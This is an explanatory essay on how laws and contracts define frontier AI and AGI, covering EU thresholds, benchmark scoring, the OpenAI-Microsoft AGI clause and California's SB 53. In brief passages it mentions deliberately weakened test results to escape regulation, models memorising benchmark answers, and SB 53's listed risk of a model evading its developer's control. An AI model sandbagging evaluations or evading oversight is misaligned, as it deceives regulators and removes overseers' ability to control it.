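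The European Union amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the regulation postponed rules for certain "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the test for systemic risk in Article 51. The Service Desk's text, current as of July 27, 2026, marks no change to that article and still links to the Commission's 2025 guidelines on which general-purpose models the duties cover.

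There are still no official technical standards for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested any and was instead pointing companies to a voluntary code of practice. Following the code doesn't give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would. But the classification already has serious consequences. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

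### Measuring "high-impact capabilities"

To apply the European definition directly, a regulator needs a way to tell whether one model matches another. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a method. The Commission's research service published this proposal by three outside experts, but it does not bind the Commission.

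They suggest testing each model on a set of existing benchmarks that cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. A statistical technique, principal component analysis, then finds the weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences among models. Earlier research found that three such combinations explained 97% of the variation. Most benchmarks therefore largely measure the same few things, so the exact choice of tests matters less than one might expect.

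The weights turn a model's results into one number, which the regulator compares with the number for a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference in their worked example, which covers four benchmarks and more than 30 models, but they leave the real choice to the authorities. A model that does badly on individual benchmarks would not have to be tested on the rest, which would save effort.

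Whether the threshold stays fixed or rises over time depends largely on the choice of reference model. If the regulator kept GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the threshold would stay fixed, and almost every serious new model would meet it as the field improved. SB 1047's comparison with the models of 2024 had the same weakness. The threshold would rise if the regulator updated the reference model as the field advanced. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, thresholds and models every six months.

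Companies normally want high scores for their advertising, but a low score on such a test would spare them the extra duties, so they might have the model do worse on purpose. The proposal includes measures against this. Those measures matter just as much when a company tries to rebut the presumption at 10^25 operations, because it then has to show that its model is inferior, and deliberately poor results would help.

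### Definitions that move with the field

Under a test that compares models with the current leaders, a model can leave the category without changing. Suppose the leading models score 60 on some index this year and 80 next year. A model that scores 60 would count as having high-impact capabilities this year but not next year.

There is a reasonable case for letting a definition stop covering older models, since the newest models have the least familiar abilities and regulators have limited time. After a year, people have had a chance to find out what a model can do and prepare for it. Banks and hospitals, for example, may have fixed the software flaws it could exploit. The case is weaker for dangers that preparation barely reduces. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen can still do so after a better model arrives.

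A definition that compares a model with the most advanced models at the time also requires knowing how capable those models are. If companies keep their most capable models for internal use, regulators may not know what level counts as the most advanced, and a developer trying to show that its model is less capable may have no access to the models it must be compared with.

Maldonado argues for a definition that changes over time in the United States, where laws in California, New York and Illinois now use a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Maldonado, this threshold has no strong technical basis and can put equally capable models under different rules. Lawmakers meant it to cover only a handful of models, but Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

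Maldonado therefore wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI, to write a "dynamic definition". The center would consult industry, base the definition on the abilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, and update it regularly. The aim is to limit the category to "the relatively small number of models whose capabilities warrant exceptional regulation".

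But this number may not stay small. Once some developers know how to build a model with a dangerous ability, others build one with less compute, and the number of models with that ability grows. A definition based on the ability would have to cover them all, while one that always covered about ten models would have to stop covering some that were still dangerous. Maldonado doesn't choose between these definitions, but Congress would have to. The European wording, which Maldonado praises, favors a small category, although the Commission can designate other models, which reduces the risk of leaving out dangerous ones.

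### AGI as a score

A fixed score avoids this problem because the required level doesn't change when better models arrive. Researchers have tried several ways to grade "general intelligence". In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the scale as separating depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). The performance levels are percentiles, which is one way to decide which humans to compare a system with. A system that beats half of a group of people is at a different level from one that beats 99% of them.

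*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt so far. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of intelligence testing. Each broad ability is worth 10% of the total score and consists of narrower abilities, and the paper describes tasks for testing these.

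| Ability (each worth up to 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

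GPT-5 is no longer among the leading models, so its total of 57% is a poor guide to how close today's models come to meeting the definition. Its ten separate scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a deficit that Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired by a zero for memory, and they recommend always reporting the ten scores along with the total.

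This would be a much clearer legal definition than "most domains or tasks". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, rates it highly because it specifies its comparison group exactly and the tests behind it have a long history. But the paper finds an important gap, which is that Hendrycks and colleagues don't state whether a system qualifies if it does the tasks only when prompted. Nothing in their ten abilities requires a system to act on its own, so one that acts only when instructed could be AGI. Both the Senate bill and Aguirre's account treat autonomy as essential.

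Grading also involves judgment, because the paper describes tasks and gives examples instead of setting fixed questions. This makes the definition more durable, since testers can always use the best tests available, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may arrive at different scores. That is fine in a scientific discussion, but in court a company's expert could score a model at 94% and the government's expert could score it at 97%, with both following the method honestly.

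Hendrycks and colleagues equate AGI with a score of 100%, and developers could easily avoid a law that did the same. One of the ten speed tests asks the system to draw as many circles as it can with a mouse in 20 seconds. A system that did badly on this test but outperformed people at everything else could score 99% without counting as AGI. Lawmakers would presumably choose a lower threshold, but the paper offers no basis for choosing 80% over 95%.

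### Combining uneven abilities

AI abilities are so uneven that the rule for combining test scores can matter more than the scores themselves. Suppose a law lists ten domains of mental work, and a system scores 150% of the human level in eight and 20% in the other two.

| Rule for combining the ten results | Result | At human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Count the domains at or above human level | 8 of 10 | Yes, by a majority |
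| Take the average | 124% | Yes |
| Cap each domain at 100%, then take the average | 84% | Only if the law accepts less than 100% |
| Take the lowest domain | 20% | No |

The average is (8 × 150 + 2 × 20) ÷ 10 = 124. With the cap, it is (8 × 100 + 2 × 20) ÷ 10 = 84, because extra strength in one domain can no longer make up for weakness in another. The Senate bill's "most domains" test is a majority rule, so this system would meet its human comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues in effect use the cap, since each ability can contribute at most 10% to the total score. Aguirre's full AGI, which does roughly all intellectual tasks at expert level, is close to a rule based on the lowest domain score.

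The result also depends on how the list divides abilities into domains. Suppose the two weak domains are vision and memory, and a regulator splits each into five narrower ones without changing the tests or the system. The system is then at human level in only eight of 18 domains, so it fails under a majority rule, and its plain average falls from 124% to about 78%. A company that wanted to keep its model outside the law's scope could argue for splitting the model's weak domains more finely.

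None of the four rules is correct in every case. Using the lowest domain makes sense for a law about machines that could replace people entirely, since one serious weakness might prevent that. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. But developers can sometimes work around a weakness. For example, they make up for missing long-term memory by feeding a model very long documents each time they use it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this inefficient and unreliable over weeks of work, but it may be good enough for a task that takes an afternoon.

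A system's score in its weakest domain is the wrong test for a law about dangerous systems. A system that excels at programming and chemistry can be dangerous even if it can't remember yesterday's conversation or judge music. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that can create pandemics or run cyberwarfare campaigns separately from AGI, and point out that such systems could be developed before AGI.

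### How benchmarks wear out

Any definition that relies on test scores also needs tests that keep working. SWE-bench Verified, which Hobbhahn and colleagues included in their basket, stopped working within two years. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects written in Python. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, changes the code, and succeeds if the changed program passes a set of automatic tests.

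OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024 and had three experts review each problem. It stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's earlier models had not solved consistently. The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name.

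That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve those honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84%. A law that applied to models scoring 85% or more would never have applied to any model, however good.

Some models solved benchmark problems that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. They could do so because the problems and their solutions are public, and models had seen some of them in training. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of solutions or problem descriptions from memory. A rising score could therefore mean that a model was better at programming or that it had seen more of the answers.

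Passing the tests didn't guarantee good work either. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review changes that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of these changes. The benchmark therefore had errors in both directions, so a regulator could not correct for them by moving the threshold up or down.

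Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. When Epoch AI improved its setup for the benchmark in February 2026, with better tools and higher limits on how much text a model could use, unchanged models scored significantly higher. A law that names a benchmark and a score without specifying the setup lets a company choose the setup that gives the result it prefers.

If European regulators had adopted Hobbhahn and colleagues' basket of six tests in 2025, one of the tests would have been discredited within about a year. Regulators would probably have noticed this at one of the six-monthly reviews, but a benchmark named in a statute could stay there until the legislature replaced it.

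### One correct answer or consistent success

Even a benchmark without such faults may not specify how often a model has to succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with one original and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

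On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then counted a success only when a model was right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variations. By that measure the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. If a law put human level at 95% on this exam, all five would qualify if it counted a single try, but none would if it required consistency. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

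Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five test models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore concentrates on known weak spots, and its figures don't measure how often models fail at ordinary work. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a model that only works with text could be considerably more reliable than its result suggests.

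Which measure a law should use depends on its purpose. Someone using a model to break into a computer network can let it try a hundred times and needs only one success, so a regulator concerned about that danger should look at the model's best attempt. Consistency matters more for the Senate bill's first characteristic, working "effectively for long stretches of time". Aguirre points out that if a job has 20 steps that must all go right, a system needs to be 97% reliable at each step just to finish the job half the time. The best models answer the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam correctly about 97% of the time on a single try.

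## Definitions by economic impact and company size

OpenAI also defines AGI by comparing AI with people, but only at work that has economic value. Its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

OpenAI promises in the Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with good values that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Under the Charter's definition of AGI, OpenAI would have to forecast when a rival's systems will outperform people at most work, and the Charter gives nobody outside the company a say in that forecast.

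### Autonomy, work and "most"

The Charter doesn't specify how long a system has to work alone to be "highly autonomous", or how much human checking it allows. For example, an accounting firm might have AI prepare every tax return and an accountant glance at each one before signing it. The AI would do nearly all the work, but a company that wanted to avoid the AGI label could argue that the signature means the AI isn't highly autonomous. It could argue this even though the firm could drop the signature the next day without changing the AI.

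The definition uses the plural "systems", so a thousand specialized programs, each better than people at one occupation, could arguably meet it together. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes a former OpenAI web page that uses the singular, "a highly autonomous system", and none of the thousand programs would meet that wording.

The Charter also doesn't limit "work" to mental work. Nursing, cooking and roofing are economically valuable, so AI without capable robots would have to qualify through other kinds of work. Fortune (2025) paraphrases the definition as performing "most economically-valuable cognitive tasks as well or better than a human". That version is much easier to meet because it leaves out physical work and lets a system qualify by equaling people. OpenAI has also defined AGI without mentioning economics, as "AI systems that are generally smarter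 than humans" (*Our vision for the future of AGI*).

The word "most" causes the largest differences. In a hypothetical economy with 1,000 occupations, AI outperforms people in 700. These are mainly the lower-paid ones, so they employ 55% of workers but account for only 40% of wages. Unpaid work in this economy, such as caring for children at home, is worth a quarter as much as all wages, and AI is no better than people at any of it.

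| What "most" counts | Share in which AI outperforms people | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 70% | Yes |
| Workers | 55% | Yes |
| Wages | 40% | No |
| Wages plus the value of unpaid work | 32% | No |

The last figure is 40 ÷ 125. Weighting by wages is probably the most natural reading, since "economically valuable" suggests measuring work by what people pay for it. But wages change when AI competes with workers. If competition halves pay in the 700 occupations and leaves other pay alone, their share of wages falls from 40% to 25% (20 ÷ 80). Replacing people would therefore move the AI further from counting as AGI. A drafter can prevent this by using the wages of a fixed year.

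Occupations also consist of many tasks. AI could be better than people at 90% of the tasks in every occupation and still not outperform them in any complete occupation, if each occupation had one essential task that still needed a person. OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, GDPval, covers tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches, a newsletter on the software industry, points out that GDPval scores single attempts at tasks, which fall well short of doing a job for months.

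The Charter also leaves out cost. A system that wrote better contracts than any lawyer but cost ten times as much could outperform lawyers without taking any of their work.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement through the companies' statements. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI stated on a former web page that its board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms excluded AGI.

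This let one party to a contract end much of the other's benefit from it. Fortune reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration.

The companies reportedly added a financial test in 2023. Under their agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The companies had not published the agreement, and this account comes from a report by The Information that Willison quotes secondhand.

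A profit of $100 billion makes little sense as a measure of intelligence. Under this definition, a price war among AI companies could delay AGI for years without changing any model, while a mediocre chatbot with a lot of advertising might qualify. The threshold makes more sense as protection for investors, because OpenAI could not withdraw its technology until that technology could earn them everything they were due. But it still left room for dispute, because it reportedly depended on the ability to generate the profits, so accountants would have to estimate future profits rather than add up past ones.

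On October 28, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft that would require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement did not specify who would sit on the panel or what definition of AGI they would use. The agreement also reduced the consequences of the panel's decision, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. But verification would still end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft.

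Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before any declaration of AGI, its models would be subject to limits on compute, which engineers can measure.

In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, the companies said the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment that made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

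| Term | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | Ended at once |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

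The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the clause is no longer in force, and The Decoder also reported that it had been removed. The research methods remained an open question until September, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Tech Trenches. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) describes another revision of the partnership on July 28, but the main change in that revision, the end of Microsoft's exclusive access, was already in the April announcement.

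OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). An AGI declaration would not have put all of that at risk, since OpenAI also buys cloud computing from Microsoft. But the two companies had good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, and within seven years they tried a board's judgment, a profit figure and an expert panel as tests for AGI, then dropped AGI as a trigger for payments. They could do that because a fixed date served them just as well, whereas a legislature worried about dangerous AI can't use a date in place of a test for danger.

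### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and said "I think it might be about this model" when discussing whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI. He presented this as his personal opinion and left readers to form their own. OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*).

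The remark had no apparent legal effect. A year earlier, a formal declaration by OpenAI's board could have taken new technology out of Microsoft's license. Between October 2025 and April 2026, a declaration would have gone to the panel. By September, no payment depended on AGI, so Brockman could call it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" in a briefing quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

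Calling a model AGI did not trigger any government review either. The American review of Astra was voluntary, and the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). The European rules depend on a model's capabilities and training compute, so they apply whatever its developer calls it.

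The launch also provided little evidence on the Charter's definition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on a test of very hard mathematics and 100% on one that involves exploiting software flaws, but few people do either kind of work for a living. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, the company's test of economically valuable work. OpenAI did publish a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which is closer to office work because it tests whether a model can complete tasks on a computer. Neither that score nor the lack of a GDPval score establishes whether Astra outperforms people at most jobs.

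### Transformative AI

Another economic definition is based on how much AI changes the world, rather than how it compares with workers. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then executive director of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He wanted a term for deciding which research to fund, and chose one that did not depend on whether a machine thinks as people do.

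The essay also gives more concrete conditions, and an AI needs to meet only one of them. One is that the AI can do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that then causes such a transition. Another is that an AI-centered technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, causes the transition itself. A third is that the AI can do the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, in 2016, without help and at a cost similar to that of human labor.

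The condition about jobs and wages avoids several problems with the Charter's wording. It includes cost, and it fixes the year at 2016, so later falls in wages can't make it harder for an AI to qualify. If the figures in the earlier example were from 2016, and an AI could do the work unaided at a similar cost, it would qualify, because it could do the jobs of 55% of workers and the condition requires only a majority of jobs or of wages.

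Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the same organization, quantified the comparison with the industrial revolution in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). The world economy's annual growth rate rose about tenfold, from about 0.1% before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. By analogy, transformative AI would raise growth from today's 2% to 3% a year to between 20% and 30%. An economy growing at 25% a year doubles in just over three years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%.

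Cotra added the condition that people use the AI everywhere it would be profitable. This separates the technology's potential from its slow adoption, so a forecaster can count an AI as transformative before growth has changed. But national statistics can't show whether an AI meets the definition, because nobody can observe how fast the economy would grow if every company had already adopted it.

### Why economic effects lag ability

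Adopting a technology takes much longer than inventing it. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes one case. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories saw large gains in productivity only in the 1920s. At first, factories replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else the same. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Owners often waited until an old factory wore out before making these changes.

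AI has spread much faster than electricity did, at least by number of users. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that ChatGPT has a billion users and that perhaps a third of Americans use it every week. But he also says that people who use it instead of a search engine may not benefit directly from a more intelligent model.

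Brockman describes further obstacles inside companies. For two years, AI could work only with programs that someone had written a special connection for, and many programs had no way to connect. Astra can operate software through the screen, as a person does, which removes much of that problem. Companies still have to decide what the AI may do, supervise it and keep track of its actions.

Gains on single tasks can be large. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with roughly 75 for its previous model, and TechRepublic reports a 57% lower cost per completed software task. These figures compare one model with another, so they don't measure how much time a company saves by replacing human work.

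A large saving at individual companies can look small in national statistics. Suppose AI halves the time needed for tasks that take up 20% of a company's working hours. The company can then produce the same output in 10% fewer hours, so its output per hour rises by about 11%. If companies with a quarter of the country's workers do this and the rest change nothing, national output per hour rises by about 2.6%. Spread over five years, that is about half a percentage point a year, which economists would find hard to distinguish from the effects of the business cycle.

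This lag matters less in a contract. The parties mostly care about money, so an economic test measures what matters to them. If they apply it late or wrongly, a court can order one to pay the other. An economic definition also suits a forecast, because forecasters need a question that will eventually have an answer, and a delay of several years does little harm.

The lag is a serious fault in a safety rule. Criminals can use a model's hacking ability long before hospitals and insurers finish their pilot projects. A system that automated AI research could quickly lead to much more capable systems, yet it would barely affect the Charter's measure because AI researchers are a tiny share of the workforce. Economic definitions also count plenty of harmless AI. A cheap, reliable program that answers customers' questions could replace a large share of call-center work without threatening anyone's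 safety. Lawmakers who want to retrain workers or tax unusual profits should still consider an economic definition, since the change in the economy is the problem they want to address.

### Revenue and training cost as conditions for regulation

AI laws also use revenue thresholds to spare small companies. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If safety reports, audits and security staff cost $5 million a year, they would take 1% of a company's revenue at that threshold, but half the revenue of a company that brings in $10 million.

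Revenue is easy to verify, but a company can build advanced AI before it has any. In April 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion, although it had not released a product. A revenue floor would exclude such a company, as well as government laboratories and charities, however much computing power they had.

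Drafters have to decide whose revenue counts. If the law counted only the revenue of the company that trains the model, a large corporation could avoid the definition by moving its training into a subsidiary with no sales. Drafters can prevent this by adding together the revenue of all companies under common ownership. It is harder to decide whether to include a large investor that doesn't control the developer. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and whether its revenue counted would depend on how the law defined control.

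A training-cost threshold is better at covering well-funded companies that have no customers, but training cost is hard to define. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that training its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. It assumed a chip rental price of $2 an hour and left out earlier research and experiments. Including failed training runs, salaries and data would make the figure much higher. SB 1047 reduced part of this uncertainty by using average cloud-computing prices.

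Per-model floors also let a company avoid coverage by dividing its spending among models. A developer that trains ten models for $40 million each stays below a floor of $100 million per model, despite spending $400 million in total. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, addressed this by counting a developer's total compute costs for training all its frontier models. This moved the law partway from regulating models toward regulating companies.

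### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that rules on frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, instead of to particular models or uses. Such a law could cover any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The law's duties would apply to the company's work as a whole, including research and systems that it never releases.

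One argument for the proposal is that most of what regulators want to inspect concerns the whole company rather than a single model. The same security team protects all the company's models from theft, and the same managers decide when to stop a training run or whether to let an AI work on its successor. A law that covers models one by one also has to define where one model ends and another begins, which is difficult when developers constantly retrain, combine and distill them. Financial regulators already take a company-wide approach, examining a bank's management and reserves as well as its individual loans.

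Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations strengthens the case for the proposal, because a spending threshold would cover Anthropic however efficiently it trained them. Spending should also remain a good indicator of the leading companies for longer than compute, because a company that finds a more efficient method usually spends the savings on more research. The threshold would still need adjusting for inflation and industry growth, but far less often than a compute threshold, which has to keep up with improvements in algorithms.

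A definition based on company size can miss a dangerous model built by a small company. Such a company could copy published methods, train its model on the answers of a larger company's model, or fine-tune a model that anyone can download. It could also build a specialized biology model, for which Executive Order 14110 set a lower compute threshold.

Defenders of regulating companies can reply that new general abilities usually appear first at the companies that spend the most. A government that supervises those companies closely can learn about a dangerous ability before it becomes cheap to develop, and use the time to fix software or restrict the sale of dangerous materials. Better security at large companies also makes their models and methods harder for small companies to obtain. And a law can add a second test to cover small developers whose models show a named dangerous ability.

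This reply works for general models, but the time gained may be short. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and chip prices stay the same, a training run that costs $300 million today will cost $50 million in a year and about $8 million in two. A start-up could afford that and still be far below a threshold of $1 billion in annual spending. The reply is weaker for specialized models, because a small company could build one before any large company has. The law therefore has to include the second test from the beginning, and that test brings back the problem of defining dangerous abilities.

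A spending or revenue floor is easiest to justify for duties that need staff and money, such as audits, security programs and regular reports. Exempting small companies from these duties loses some information but avoids costs that could put them out of business. A floor makes much less sense in a ban. If a law banned only companies with more than $500 million in revenue from building a system that could overpower a government, everyone else would still be free to build it.

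## Definitions by named dangerous abilities

A law can list the abilities that would let an AI system cause mass harm and impose duties based on them. Executive Order 14110 contained such a list. Most lists include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human oversight, and AI companies usually add the automation of AI research. This kind of definition doesn't depend on how a system compares with people overall, so it can cover a model that is good at little except hacking and exclude one that translates every language perfectly.

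*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* distinguishes two ways to describe an ability. A definition can give specific, objective criteria, which suits a regulation that an agency can update quickly. Or it can use general terms and leave the assessment to whoever interprets the law later, which is more typical of a statute. California, New York and Illinois chose general terms in their frontier AI laws and left most of the interpretation to the companies.

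The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That description fits, since none of the laws bans a model or limits how capable a model may be. The paper calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

One duty in the California law goes beyond transparency, because it makes a company's voluntary safety promises legally binding. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each penalty is small for the companies concerned, at less than 0.2% of their annual revenue, which exceeds $500 million.

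*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind this design. Legislating too early may lock in bad policy, but waiting too long leaves people exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better laws.

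### Which developers and models SB 53 covers

SB 53 starts from the term "foundation model", which it defines as a model with broad training data, "generality of output" and the ability to adapt to many tasks. A model that only designs proteins probably lacks generality of output, however much compute its training uses. Executive Order 14110, by contrast, set a lower compute threshold for biological models than for general ones.

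A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Suppose a developer uses 7×10^25 operations for pretraining and 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning, then another 2×10^25 for an update six months later. The total is now 1.1×10^26, so the updated model is a frontier model, although the original was not. The text doesn't mention the compute used to train a larger model that the developer then distilled into a smaller one.

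A "frontier developer" must have used that much compute itself, or intend to. This includes a company that has just begun a very large training run, but not a start-up that fine-tunes another company's giant model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with companies under common control, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

All frontier developers have to publish basic information with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers have to write a framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments, and only they face civil penalties. A company with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with 2×10^26 operations has legal duties, but the law sets no fine for violating them.

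Most of SB 53's duties apply to individual models. A developer's framework must cover its frontier models, and the law encourages but does not require companies to report incidents involving smaller ones. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below the compute threshold, so the law does not require Anthropic to assess them for catastrophic risk, though the company can choose to include them in its framework.

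SB 53's protections for whistleblowers are broader because they refer to foundation models of any size. If a safety engineer reasonably believes that a model trained with 9×10^25 operations poses a catastrophic risk, the company may not punish the engineer for telling the attorney general, even though SB 53 does not require the company to look for that risk.

### The definition of "catastrophic risk"

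Compute decides which models SB 53 covers, and a list of dangers decides what large developers must look for in them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. These are death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

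- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The thresholds produce some odd results. An incident with 51 serious injuries is large enough, but one with 50 deaths and $900 million in damage is not. A fall in share prices does not count as damage, so an attack that destroyed $500 million of a bank's property and cut its market value by $50 billion would be too small. The meaning of "single incident" is also open to dispute. If an AI agent stole $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, it would take $2 billion, but a company could argue that these were 200,000 separate thefts.

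The condition about human oversight leaves a larger gap. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step while it shuts down hospitals across the state, the attack falls outside the second item on the list because a human supervised it, even though the victims suffer the same harm as in an unsupervised attack. Executive Order 14110 covered any model that enabled powerful cyber operations, whether or not a person was directing it. California's legislators may have wanted to leave human-directed attacks to ordinary criminal law, but a developer testing its model beforehand would look for much the same hacking ability in both cases.

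The weapons item has a different limit, which excludes anything the model tells a user that people could already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This is sensible for a model that repeats a textbook. It is much harder to apply to a model that collects steps from 200 scientific papers, corrects the mistakes and explains what to do when an experiment fails, because that guidance may not exist elsewhere even if every fact in it is public.

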